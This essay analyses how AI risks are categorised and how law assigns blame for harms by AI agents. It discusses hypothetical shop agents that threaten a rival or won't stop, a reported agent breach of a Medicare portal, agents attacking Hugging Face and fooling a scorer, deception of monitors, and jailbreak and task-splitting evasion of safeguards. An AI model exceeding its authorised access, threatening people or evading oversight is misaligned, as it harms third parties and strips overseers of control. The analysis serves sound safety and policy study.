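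Safety researchers have usually classified the case as malicious use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses it as an example of malicious actors intentionally creating rogue AIs, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* uses it as an example of individual bad actors. This classification assumes that the user meant the order he gave. Somebody who publishes a video of his doomsday agent is more likely to be joking or making a point than to want everyone dead. If the agent had been capable enough to carry out the order, he would have got what he asked for but not what he wanted, as in the stories about wishes that Norbert Wiener cited. Screening for malicious customers might not catch him.

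### Krueger and structural risk

When Krueger wrote, many people divided AI risk into accidents and misuse, with "accident" covering any harm from a system behaving in ways its makers didn't intend, including misalignment. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, because he thinks this happens by default with any unregulated technology that can seriously harm outsiders. He objects to calling the result an accident because that absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests villains when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are somewhat selfish, he argues, so they will accept some risk of destroying it in return for a large personal benefit. He therefore thinks most existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change.

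The term comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents focus mainly on the last step before the harm, and so look for a malicious person to restrain or an engineer who should have been more careful. But in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

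AI can change the incentives that people face. If better data analysis let governments find one another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a purely defensive government might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Incentives can also change how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the brake. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

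Bob's case is a good example of structural risk, because if he had refused the business AI, his business would have struggled and his competitors would have bought theirs anyway. The trading firm is a partial example. Rivalry may explain why it tolerated such a loosely supervised system, but it could have limited what the system could see. Incentives explain little about the kidnapping rehearsal, which the group could have prevented by keeping and reading the logs.

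Many of the replies to Krueger were about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah found "accident" more accusing than "structural", at least for products. He noted that people called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blamed Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggested to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that people who don't talk about structure will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

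None of them tested how people assign blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026) came close in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, in which participants read about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
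| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI sought influence and chose hacking to get it | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user who supplied an innocent goal about as much as the user who supplied none. Their judgments depended on who chose the harmful means. This supports part of Krueger's worry, since an operator who asks an AI only to make money can expect other people to put most of the blame on the AI. But when Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. So people don't seem inclined to excuse developers. The experiments used one small crime and did not vary the word "accident", so they can't settle the argument about what that word implies.

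Krueger's claim that *most* of the risk is structural has a more serious problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which he recommends as a primer, mainly argues that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a product of incentives. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help, but not what proportion of the risk is structural. Krueger could instead say that, for most routes to catastrophe, changing incentives would reduce the danger more than anything else would. That is a strong claim, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

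Some structural claims have better evidence than others. The Uber case shows that pressure can lead to a death from a known hazard. There is little evidence of harms from large numbers of AI agents acting at once. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the examples of agents flooding emergency phone lines and financial agents withdrawing money together, and describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

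### What the people who switched it on wanted

Steven Byrnes asked Krueger about a simpler distinction: when an AI kills everyone, did the people who turned it on want that? Byrnes finds that newcomers assume he must mean a disaster those people wanted, because an unintended one sounds like science fiction, and that they keep assuming this however often he corrects them.

The distinction works for that purpose, but it is less useful for sorting the cases above, because almost all of them fall on the same side of it. Bob, the trading firm, the testers and the failed dictator all got an outcome they didn't want. The kidnappers wanted part of what happened, and ChaosGPT's user asked for something he probably didn't want. A developer who knew only that an outcome was unwanted would not know whether to investigate the customer, the model or the market.

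The test also depends on what counts as wanting. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did, and added that a known side effect is not an accident. Bob's case depends on this distinction. People can also easily revise their account of what they wanted once they know the outcome. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that unless people fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He compares this requirement with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Anyone applying Byrnes's test would have to ask what the builders of the agent with self-chosen goals wanted when they switched it on, since the takeovers gave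 them a reason to remember it differently.

Later in the thread under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Byrnes himself imagined a case that fits neither category. The generals of two warring countries each tell a very capable AI to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Each AI did what its side wanted, and he didn't think either side had to count as a bad actor. He agreed that accident and misuse don't form a good dichotomy for extinction risks, though he regards such cases as exceptions that people can usually set aside. Krueger answered that the designers surely didn't intend everyone to die, and that "intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". Großmann makes the related point that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful collective.

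### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In an October talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AIs are agents, he argues, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something by itself. After that first instruction, events may look much the same as if the AI had decided to do it unprompted. He also argues that much of the technical work against the two dangers overlaps.

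His other argument is that neither label is specific enough for policy. Most of the worst biological weapons probably come from states, although people usually discuss them as a misuse problem in which terrorists get hold of an openly available model. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it openly, and against them open models might mainly help the defence. Misalignment covers equally varied problems, such as a misaligned system on a server in the Bahamas, one that a company has deployed to a million people, and one that runs throughout a major military.

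Ngo's alternative is the misaligned coalition, a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He thinks that for most purposes nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of such a group, and that nobody may know. He considers the difference between small and large coalitions more important. Small ones become more dangerous as AI spreads, and large ones as control of AI is centralised. He hopes a common frame will keep people who fear one kind from falling out with people who fear the other, a division he suggests might otherwise follow party lines.

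The failed dictator fits the idea best. Police or soldiers trying to stop his takeover would face the same drones and stolen money whether his AI was loyal or waiting to turn on him, and they would have little time to find out which. The real intrusions also support the idea. The operators of GTG-1002 and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both used stolen credentials to get further into other people's systems, and a defender looking at a login record might have had trouble telling whether a human was in charge.

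Other cases fit the definition badly. Bob bought a product that was on sale, so he belongs to no coalition that is grabbing power illegitimately. The trading system breaks the law, but its only goal is profit. In the story of the self-chosen goals, the system gains control of the world's capital through corporate takeovers, and whether that is illegitimate depends on laws that nobody wrote with an AI buyer in mind. The definition would also exclude most gradual and lawful losses of control.

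Who is in charge also matters when people can intervene. The kidnappers could call off their plan because the system obeyed them, while the owner in variant D could not. Arresting or bargaining with a human leader helps only if the AIs obey him. Ngo allows for exceptions by claiming only that the question doesn't matter "most of the time".

The merged category also hides information needed to set research priorities. In the simple model of takeover risk, (1 − *a*)*T* + *aM*, *a* is the chance that alignment works, *T* is the risk of AI takeover if it fails, and *M* is the risk of human takeover if it works. When *a* is 50 per cent, swapping the values of *T* and *M* leaves the total unchanged, so someone who tracked only the risk from misaligned coalitions would see no difference between the two cases. But better alignment lowers the total if *T* is larger and raises it if *M* is larger.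 With invented values of 5 per cent for *T* and 20 per cent for *M*, raising *a* from 50 to 90 per cent increases the total from 12.5 to 18.5 per cent. Anyone deciding whether to fund alignment research therefore needs separate estimates of *T* and *M*.

### Concentration of power as its own family

Other writers keep misuse and misalignment as categories and add others. *Alignment is not all you need* lists three problems outside the usual categories: race dynamics, the chance that the first to build advanced AI will gain permanent dominance, and the loss of economic leverage once AI produces all the wealth. An essay from July 2026, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts the ways AI could go very badly into five families that may overlap: catastrophic misuse, such as attacks with biological or cyber weapons; misalignment and loss of control; concentration of power among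 a few people; a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries; and a "hot mess" of many causes together.

Seizing power is worth separating from misuse because the two call for opposite measures. The obvious response to misuse is control, for instance letting only governments and trusted companies use the best models. But a government or company might be the one that seizes power, and the obvious response to that danger is to distribute strong AI to the press, courts, legislatures and ordinary citizens as well. Many people would call a coup by a leader with AI soldiers misuse. If officials then apply the usual remedy for misuse, they may limit AI access to the very people they should worry about.

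This is a good reason, and it seems the most practical argument for a new category. It is much like Ngo's observation about small and large actors, but it doesn't require anyone to give up the older words. The category is also untidy because concentration of power is an outcome, whereas misuse and misalignment are ways a disaster comes about. A misaligned AI could concentrate power by helping a man it meant to discard later. In Bob's future, machines hold extremely concentrated power, so the essay's scheme would put that future under loss of control. A small elite that grew rich from AI without breaking any law or harming anyone on purpose does fit the new category, and neither misuse nor misalignment would describe it.

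The "hot mess" family is the author's best guess about how things would go wrong, if they did. The example starts with job losses and public anger, moves through a terrorist attack and secret government programmes, and ends with a first strike by one side in an arms race. This may well be the most realistic picture, but since it covers any combination of causes, it is hard to see what event could count against it or what anyone should do differently because of it.

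*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* also makes a more testable claim about mixed cases, that the misalignment of current models is "bounded". On this view, a model might follow the letter of a task and not the spirit, or be so eager that it breaks limits any user would take for granted, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. If so, the goal a person supplies is a good guide to the kind of harm to expect, and an agent with a harmless goal is most likely to do harm while pursuing that goal. The essay is informal and doesn't defend the claim at length. The attack on Hugging Face mostly fits the claim, since the agents were trying to pass the test they had been set. The agents that sacrificed their own runs to help the others fit it less well.

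### Keeping two labels and allowing both

One can also treat misuse and misalignment as separate questions, so that a single case can count as both. Google DeepMind's scheme does this, grouping risks by the measures that work against them, as the summary page *Risk Areas* explains. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) distinguish four mechanisms by which a disaster can start: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. These can feed one another, as when competition weakens safeguards. But each can have its own causes and need its own safeguards, so their interaction is no reason to combine them into one universal equation.

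They also separate how a disaster starts from how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why people can't recover, and each step needs its own evidence. This partly agrees with Ngo's argument. A human order and a misaligned goal can lead to the same chain of events, so a barrier late in the chain may stop both, while a barrier at the start, such as refusing a customer, stops only one.

Incident researchers can put this approach into practice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 AI incidents, has one coding question on where the harm first arose: in the system's own behaviour, in how people used it, or in wider systems such as labour markets. A second covers whether the harm came from the provider's intended use or from misuse and, for misuse, whether the deployer, the user or an outside party was responsible. The kidnapping rehearsal would count as misuse by a user, and the harm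 to the stranger arguably arose in the system's own behaviour. Bob's purchase would be an intended use whose harm arose in wider systems. With a single label, a researcher could record only one of the two answers for each case.

Krueger complained in 2023 that every use of "misuse" and "misalignment" he could recall treated them as a dichotomy, except those that mentioned structural risk. That complaint is now weaker, at least against careful writers, because DeepMind's plan and the 2026 essay both state that their categories overlap. Overlapping categories do make it easier to miscalculate the combined probability. If misuse plays a part in 5 per cent of possible futures, misalignment in 10 per cent, and both in 3 per cent, the chance of at least one is 12 per cent, not 15.

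The table sets the cases against the proposals. It treats ChaosGPT as if it had worked.

| Case | Did those who switched it on want the outcome? | Could one actor have prevented it? | Illegitimate bid for power? | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's business AI | No, but he expected it | No | Not clearly | Misalignment |
| Trading system | They wanted the profit, not the crimes | Yes, the firm | No | Misalignment |
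| Kidnapping rehearsal | They wanted the blackmail, not the abduction | Yes, the group | Yes | Both |
| Model told to be autonomous | No | Yes, the testers | Yes, by the AI | Misalignment |
| Self-chosen goals | In part | Yes, the builders | Unclear | Misalignment, except perhaps with its builders at first |
| Failed dictator | No | Perhaps | Yes | Both |
| ChaosGPT | Asked for, probably not wanted | Yes, the user | Yes | Misuse, if the user meant it |

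The last column gives a developer somewhere to start looking, which the other columns don't do for most rows. But the people in several rows have no label. Bob, the trading firm and the incautious builders all helped cause a disaster without intending harm, and "misalignment" describes only the machine. Krueger's criticism applies to these rows. His remedy of talking about structure suits Bob, but not a firm that could have restricted its system's access to data in an afternoon.

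A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested classifying people's state of mind on a finer scale borrowed from law. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of a side effect) and negligence (a risk they should have known about), down to accident. Bob is roughly reckless or obliquely intentional, depending on how sure he is. The trading firm is probably negligent. The shop owner in variant C would be reckless if he had realized that "never back down" might lead to threats, and negligent if he hadn't but should have.

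In the thread under Krueger's post, Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence" for misalignment risk in general. Bensinger objected that researchers who didn't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was about somebody else, and that arguments about developers' psychology would distract from the AI's properties. That is a good reason not to replace a word about machines with a word about people, but it doesn't count against recording both the people's fault and the machine's behavior. For the kidnapping rehearsal, the record would show that the group intended blackmail, that it was at least negligent towards the stranger when it erased the logs unread, and that the system began a rehearsal nobody had approved. The police would need the first two entries, and the system's developer would need the third.

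## How the law assigns responsibility

Courts already assess a person's fault separately from what happened, and they have long dealt with people who act through someone else and let that person choose the means. The rules below come mainly from English and American law, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI agents.

### Acting through an innocent agent

A person who uses someone unaware of what is going on, such as a small child or a deceived courier, to carry out a crime is treated in law as having committed it. Lawyers call the go-between an innocent agent. In the English case R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her young son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the murder conviction of the mother,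 who had intended the death but hadn't chosen who would give the poison or when.

The criminal law scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied this idea to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He called it "perpetration via another", the first of his three models of liability. The AI is in the position of the child, and the criminal is whichever programmer or user wanted the crime. This fits variant A, where the owner orders the smear campaign and it makes no difference that the agent wrote the reviews. It fits the GTG-1002 espionage campaign even better, because Claude apparently believed it was helping with a security test, much as the nurse believed she had been given medicine.

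The model doesn't reach variant B, because the owner wanted revenue and had no crime in mind.

### When the agent goes further than the plan

In some American states, a person who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime an accomplice commits, if that crime was a natural and probable consequence of the first. The rule is controversial. The UK Supreme Court narrowed a related English rule in R v Jogee (2016), holding that foreseeing the further crime is only evidence of having intended it.

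Hallevy's second model applies the rule to two situations. In the first, a person intends no crime but should have foreseen that the system might commit one. Hallevy imagines an autopilot, programmed to protect its mission, that treats the pilot as a threat and kills him when he tries to turn back from a storm. Under this model, the programmers are not guilty of murder but may be guilty of an offence that requires only negligence. In the second situation, a person sets the system to commit one crime and it commits a different one. Hallevy would hold that person responsible for the crime it committed as if he had intended it.

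Variants B and C resemble the autopilot case, and D resembles the planned crime that grew. An owner who orders fake reviews to hurt a rival could probably foresee other attacks on the rival's business, such as the frozen account. It is less clear whether the owner could foresee threats to the rival's staff.

An accomplice can sometimes escape liability for later crimes by withdrawing in time, but that rule assumes that the others are responsible people who carry on by their own choice. If the agent in D is legally just a tool, the owner can't withdraw merely by calling a halt. In R v Miller (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. By the same reasoning, the owner in D should cut off the agent's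 access to his accounts and warn the rival.

### Employers and employees

Civil courts make employers pay compensation for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver was doing the job it had hired him for, though in a forbidden way. Under this rule, the owner in variant B would owe his rival compensation even if he had written "no threats" in the system prompt.

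An employer usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes while on business of their own. Applying this rule to D gives a strange result, because the more completely the agent ignores its owner, the stronger the owner's defence becomes.

The doctrine also requires an employee who has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't commit one, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy.

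### Carelessness and missing intentions

The owner in variant C was at least negligent and perhaps reckless. Blackmail generally requires intent, though, so neither negligence nor recklessness makes him guilty of it. The rival could sue for negligence, but courts mostly award compensation for injury and damaged property, and are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

Swiss police have already dealt with a mild version of this problem. Two artists gave a program a weekly bitcoin budget to buy random items from an illegal online market. It bought ecstasy, among other things, and the police seized the program and its purchases. The artists hadn't ordered drugs, but they had accepted the risk that the program would buy them. The authorities chose not to prosecute.

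Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think liability should not depend on intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they warn that people could otherwise escape liability by using AI programs, which have no intentions in the human sense. They would hold the people who build, deploy and use the programs to objective standards. A court could presume that these people intended the foreseeable results, require reasonable care, or hold them liable regardless of fault. In the professors' view, replacing a human agent with an AI should not reduce the care a person owes.

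This would close much of the gap in variants B and C. Courts would still have to decide what reasonable care is, and there is no settled practice on how often a shopkeeper should read his agent's logs. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* lists predictability and the lack of well-defined standards of care among the main obstacles to convicting anyone of negligence, and favours new regulation. Developers may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing them for this reason misplaces responsibility. Nobody could have predicted the exact post that the agent MJ Rathbun would write about a volunteer, but it is much easier to foresee that an agent told not to stand down might attack someone.

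The table applies each doctrine to the shop.

| Doctrine | A: smear ordered | B: unrequested threat | C: "never back down" | D: won't stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agent | Owner guilty | No, he intended no crime | No, unless he meant it as a hint | Owner guilty of the fake reviews |
| Natural and probable consequences | Not needed | Only a negligence offence, if one exists | Same as B, with a stronger case | May extend to the frozen account and the threats |
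| Employer's liability | Owner pays | Owner pays, if courts extend the rule to AI | Same as B | Owner pays, perhaps only until the halt |
| Negligence or recklessness | Not needed | Weak without some earlier warning | Strong on fault, but the loss is only money | Strong if he left its access in place |

### An agent with duties of its own

Hallevy's third model would convict the AI itself if it performed the forbidden act with the required state of mind. One objection is that a conviction is of little use without a person behind the AI. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the authorities can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable responsible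 human. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would separate an AI's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional, which would not require the AI to have legal personhood.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose preventing crimes by giving AI agents legal duties. They argue that developers should build agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse when the person they work for wants something illegal. Older proposals required translating statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws as written.

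Such an agent would refuse to write the fake reviews in A and D. It wouldn't send the threat in B, which is probably blackmail and may also be an illegal attempt to fix prices. In C, it would follow "never back down" only as far as the law allows. Nobody would need to establish what the owner meant.

The proposal has limits even if developers can make it work. An agent can do a great deal of harm without breaking the law. For example, a cruel but honest post about a volunteer may be legal. An agent also needs to know the facts to apply the law, so a person who lies about them, as the GTG-1002 operators did, may still get its help. Obedience to the law may also be little protection against a government that can rewrite it.

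### California's SB 53 and the EU code

Recent rules for AI developers mostly avoid the question of intent. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

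- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature mentions "malicious uses and malfunctions" in its findings, but the definition doesn't depend on who supplied the goal. If the damage were large enough, the threat in variant B would count as extortion without proof of what the agent intended. The unread logs in C would help show that nobody was overseeing the agent, and the agent in D would be evading its user's control.

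The clause on oversight doesn't require the oversight to be well meant. Read literally, the definition could exclude a cyberattack that criminals supervise closely, however much damage it did, even though it would cover the same attack by an unsupervised agent. The GTG-1002 operators, for example, approved each stage of their attacks. A court might decide that a few minutes of review isn't "meaningful", but that wouldn't cover criminals who reviewed each stage more thoroughly.

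Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test of hacking skill rather than deception, so the exception may not apply. It is less clear whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI in the relevant sense, since much of their effort went into fooling a scorer. These duties apply only to developers, so an operator like the shop owner would not have to report.

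The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and resistance to having goals changed among the possible sources.

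The description doesn't specify whose intent matters, or which people must keep control. An AI that obeyed only a dictator would still be under human control, so a takeover by that dictator would not fit this category well. The Code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies developers should consider, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the model's place would have. This is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues propose, but the Code only treats it as something to assess.

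### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spends per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that it was supposed to find publicly available statistics. When it couldn't get the data it was looking for, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. It read internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. This is variant B with a government portal in place of the rival, because the goal was harmless and nobody had authorised the means.

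OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email the agency responsible until 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that agents can be used "in an accidental way", as had happened here, and that others might do such things intentionally. The word "used" doesn't quite fit this case, because nobody had used the agent to break in.

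A prosecution would be difficult if the breach was an accident. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence. He said that an AI agent can't have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had both. Dana McKay of RMIT University thought it "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, because the models are "programmed to overcome obstacles".

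Her point could matter in court. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a company can be at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that training sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds. But it is doubtful that rewarding a model counts as corporate culture, because Parliament wrote the provision with human employees in mind.

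In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. Officials will consider options for criminal penalties, a less definite step than the HeadTopics headline *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* suggests. The plans also include a safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting, with legislation expected in 2027. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the Medicare breach.

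Edison (2026), in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, describes two criminal options. The law could punish egregious breaches of safety standards, or it could create an offence of failing to prevent harm for companies that didn't take reasonable precautions. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors have to prove the bribery, but not that the managers knew about it. An AI agent can't commit the underlying offence, so the new law would have to define the forbidden conduct without requiring a guilty mind, perhaps by borrowing California's test of what would be a crime if a human did it. The government hasn't yet said how much knowledge or negligence by the company it would require.

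### The American investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objects to treating agents like people. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. This fairly describes variant A but doesn't cover the Medicare breach, where the tool did something other than what it was told to do.

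The FTC may not need to settle that question. Without proving intent, it can act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. This is much like the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. But the best-documented victims are a technology company and a foreign government agency, so the FTC would have to show harm to consumers, or that the companies misled them about safety. Keith (2026) reported on 1 October, in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, that the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

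None of this would help the rival in variant B much. Its loss is too small for SB 53 and, because it is purely financial, falls outside most negligence claims, and nobody intended the threat. Its best move may be to write to the owner about what happened. In the law of agency, someone who learns what was done on his behalf and knowingly keeps the benefit can become responsible for it, as if he had authorised it from the start. A court would again have to extend a rule about human agents to a machine, but the owner could no longer claim that he didn't know.

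## Which safeguards act on which part

The rival in variant B can do little once the threat has arrived, so safeguards that would have stopped the email matter more. The harm involves six parts: the person, the goal he supplies, the AI's plan, the capability behind that plan, the AI's actions, and the aftermath, including any response. Most safeguards act on only one or two of these. Checking the owner's identity, for example, wouldn't have improved the agent's plan.

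### Google DeepMind's two plans

Shah and colleagues have separate plans for misuse and misalignment. The misuse plan tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. The developer works out how somebody could do severe harm with a model, then tests whether the model is capable of helping. Because safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, the developer adds them only if the tests show that it is. A red team then tries to defeat the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, because a real attacker might try much harder than the red team.

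The misalignment plan has two lines of defence. The developer tries to train a model that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, so it limits the model's access, logs its actions and monitors it for unusual behaviour.

Both plans include monitoring and access limits, but the misuse plan limits which customers can use the model, while the misalignment plan limits what the model itself can access. Shops have smaller versions of most of these tools.

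### Checking the person and the request

A developer can ask customers for government-issued identification, check their names against lists of known terrorists, and ask how they plan to use the model. It can then reserve the model's riskiest abilities for people with a good reason to use them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the example of university researchers in virology.

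Shah and colleagues take much of this from banking. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments to stay under the limit, so lawmakers made such splitting a crime. A developer could similarly penalise customers who try to evade its monitoring. The GTG-1002 operators did something like splitting payments when they broke an intrusion into tasks that looked harmless. But honest customers also give models work in small pieces, so the developer would need other evidence of evasion.

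An account ban stops someone only until they open another account or find another supplier. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. Some companies' safeguards resisted attack well, while others were broken quickly and cheaply, and the results also varied by subject. An attacker blocked by one company can therefore try another company's model.

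Other safeguards apply to the goal instead of the person. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training seems shallow. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of its effect comes from changing the first few tokens of the model's answer. An attacker who gets the model past those tokens may get the rest of a harmful answer. Developers can also train a model on known jailbreaks, but similar work on image recognition has been discouraging. After about a decade and more than 9,000 papers, researchers can still easily fool an image classifier if they have access to its internals.

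Classifiers add a separate check on requests and answers. To save computation, a developer can check everything with a smaller model and pass the doubtful cases to a larger one. When the check finds misuse, the developer can end the conversation, insert a reminder that the model should probably refuse, or switch the customer to a weaker model. Switching to a weaker model lets the developer keep learning about the attacker, provided the attacker doesn't notice.

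All of these safeguards can work against variant A, where the order is openly harmful. They can't do much about the order "keep revenue growing", because a filter that blocked it would have to turn away most businesses.

### Shaping the plan

In variant B the agent came up with the threat, so a safeguard has to change how the agent plans. People can train a model not to make threats only if they can tell when it has made one, which is hard when its work is long or technical. To address this, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge what an AI has done.

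In one version, called debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but a person can quickly judge a few suspicious lines that a second AI flags. In the shop's case, one copy might tell the judge that a certain email amounts to blackmail, so the judge wouldn't need to read a month of correspondence. Debate depends on lies being harder to hide than to expose, and whether they are is still an open research question.

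Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models too heavily on human approval can make them deceptive or sycophantic. For example, an agent that has learned to please its owner may leave the threat out of its weekly summary.

A developer can also train the agent to tell its user what it is doing, to ask before important and irreversible steps, and to pause if the user reacts worse than expected. Such an agent would have asked the owner in B, and in D it would have stopped when the user got scared. In C it would also have asked, but the person it asked wasn't reading. People can easily give this protection up, as MJ Rathbun's operator did by telling the agent not to ask.

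Shah and colleagues also suggest bounded autonomy, in which an agent does well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources. They cite the argument that most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines, needs expertise more than independence. The shop owner could replace "keep revenue growing" with "draft this week's offers for me to approve". He would lose some convenience, and Shah and colleagues expect users to want to give agents more autonomy as the agents become more reliable.

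He could also write limits on the agent's methods into the prompt. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read their limits, so something also has to enforce written limits. None of these measures protects the rival in A if they only make the agent more faithful to its owner, a tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. To protect the rival, the agent has to respect some limits that the owner can't remove.

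### Withholding the capability

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* divides misuse safeguards into those that gate a capability and those that shape it. Gating leaves the model able to do the dangerous thing but restricts who can get it to, for instance by monitoring requests. Shaping tries to produce a model that can't do it. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, or try to make a trained model "unlearn" the dangerous knowledge. Neither method is reliable, because much dangerous knowledge is also useful for harmless work, and researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it.

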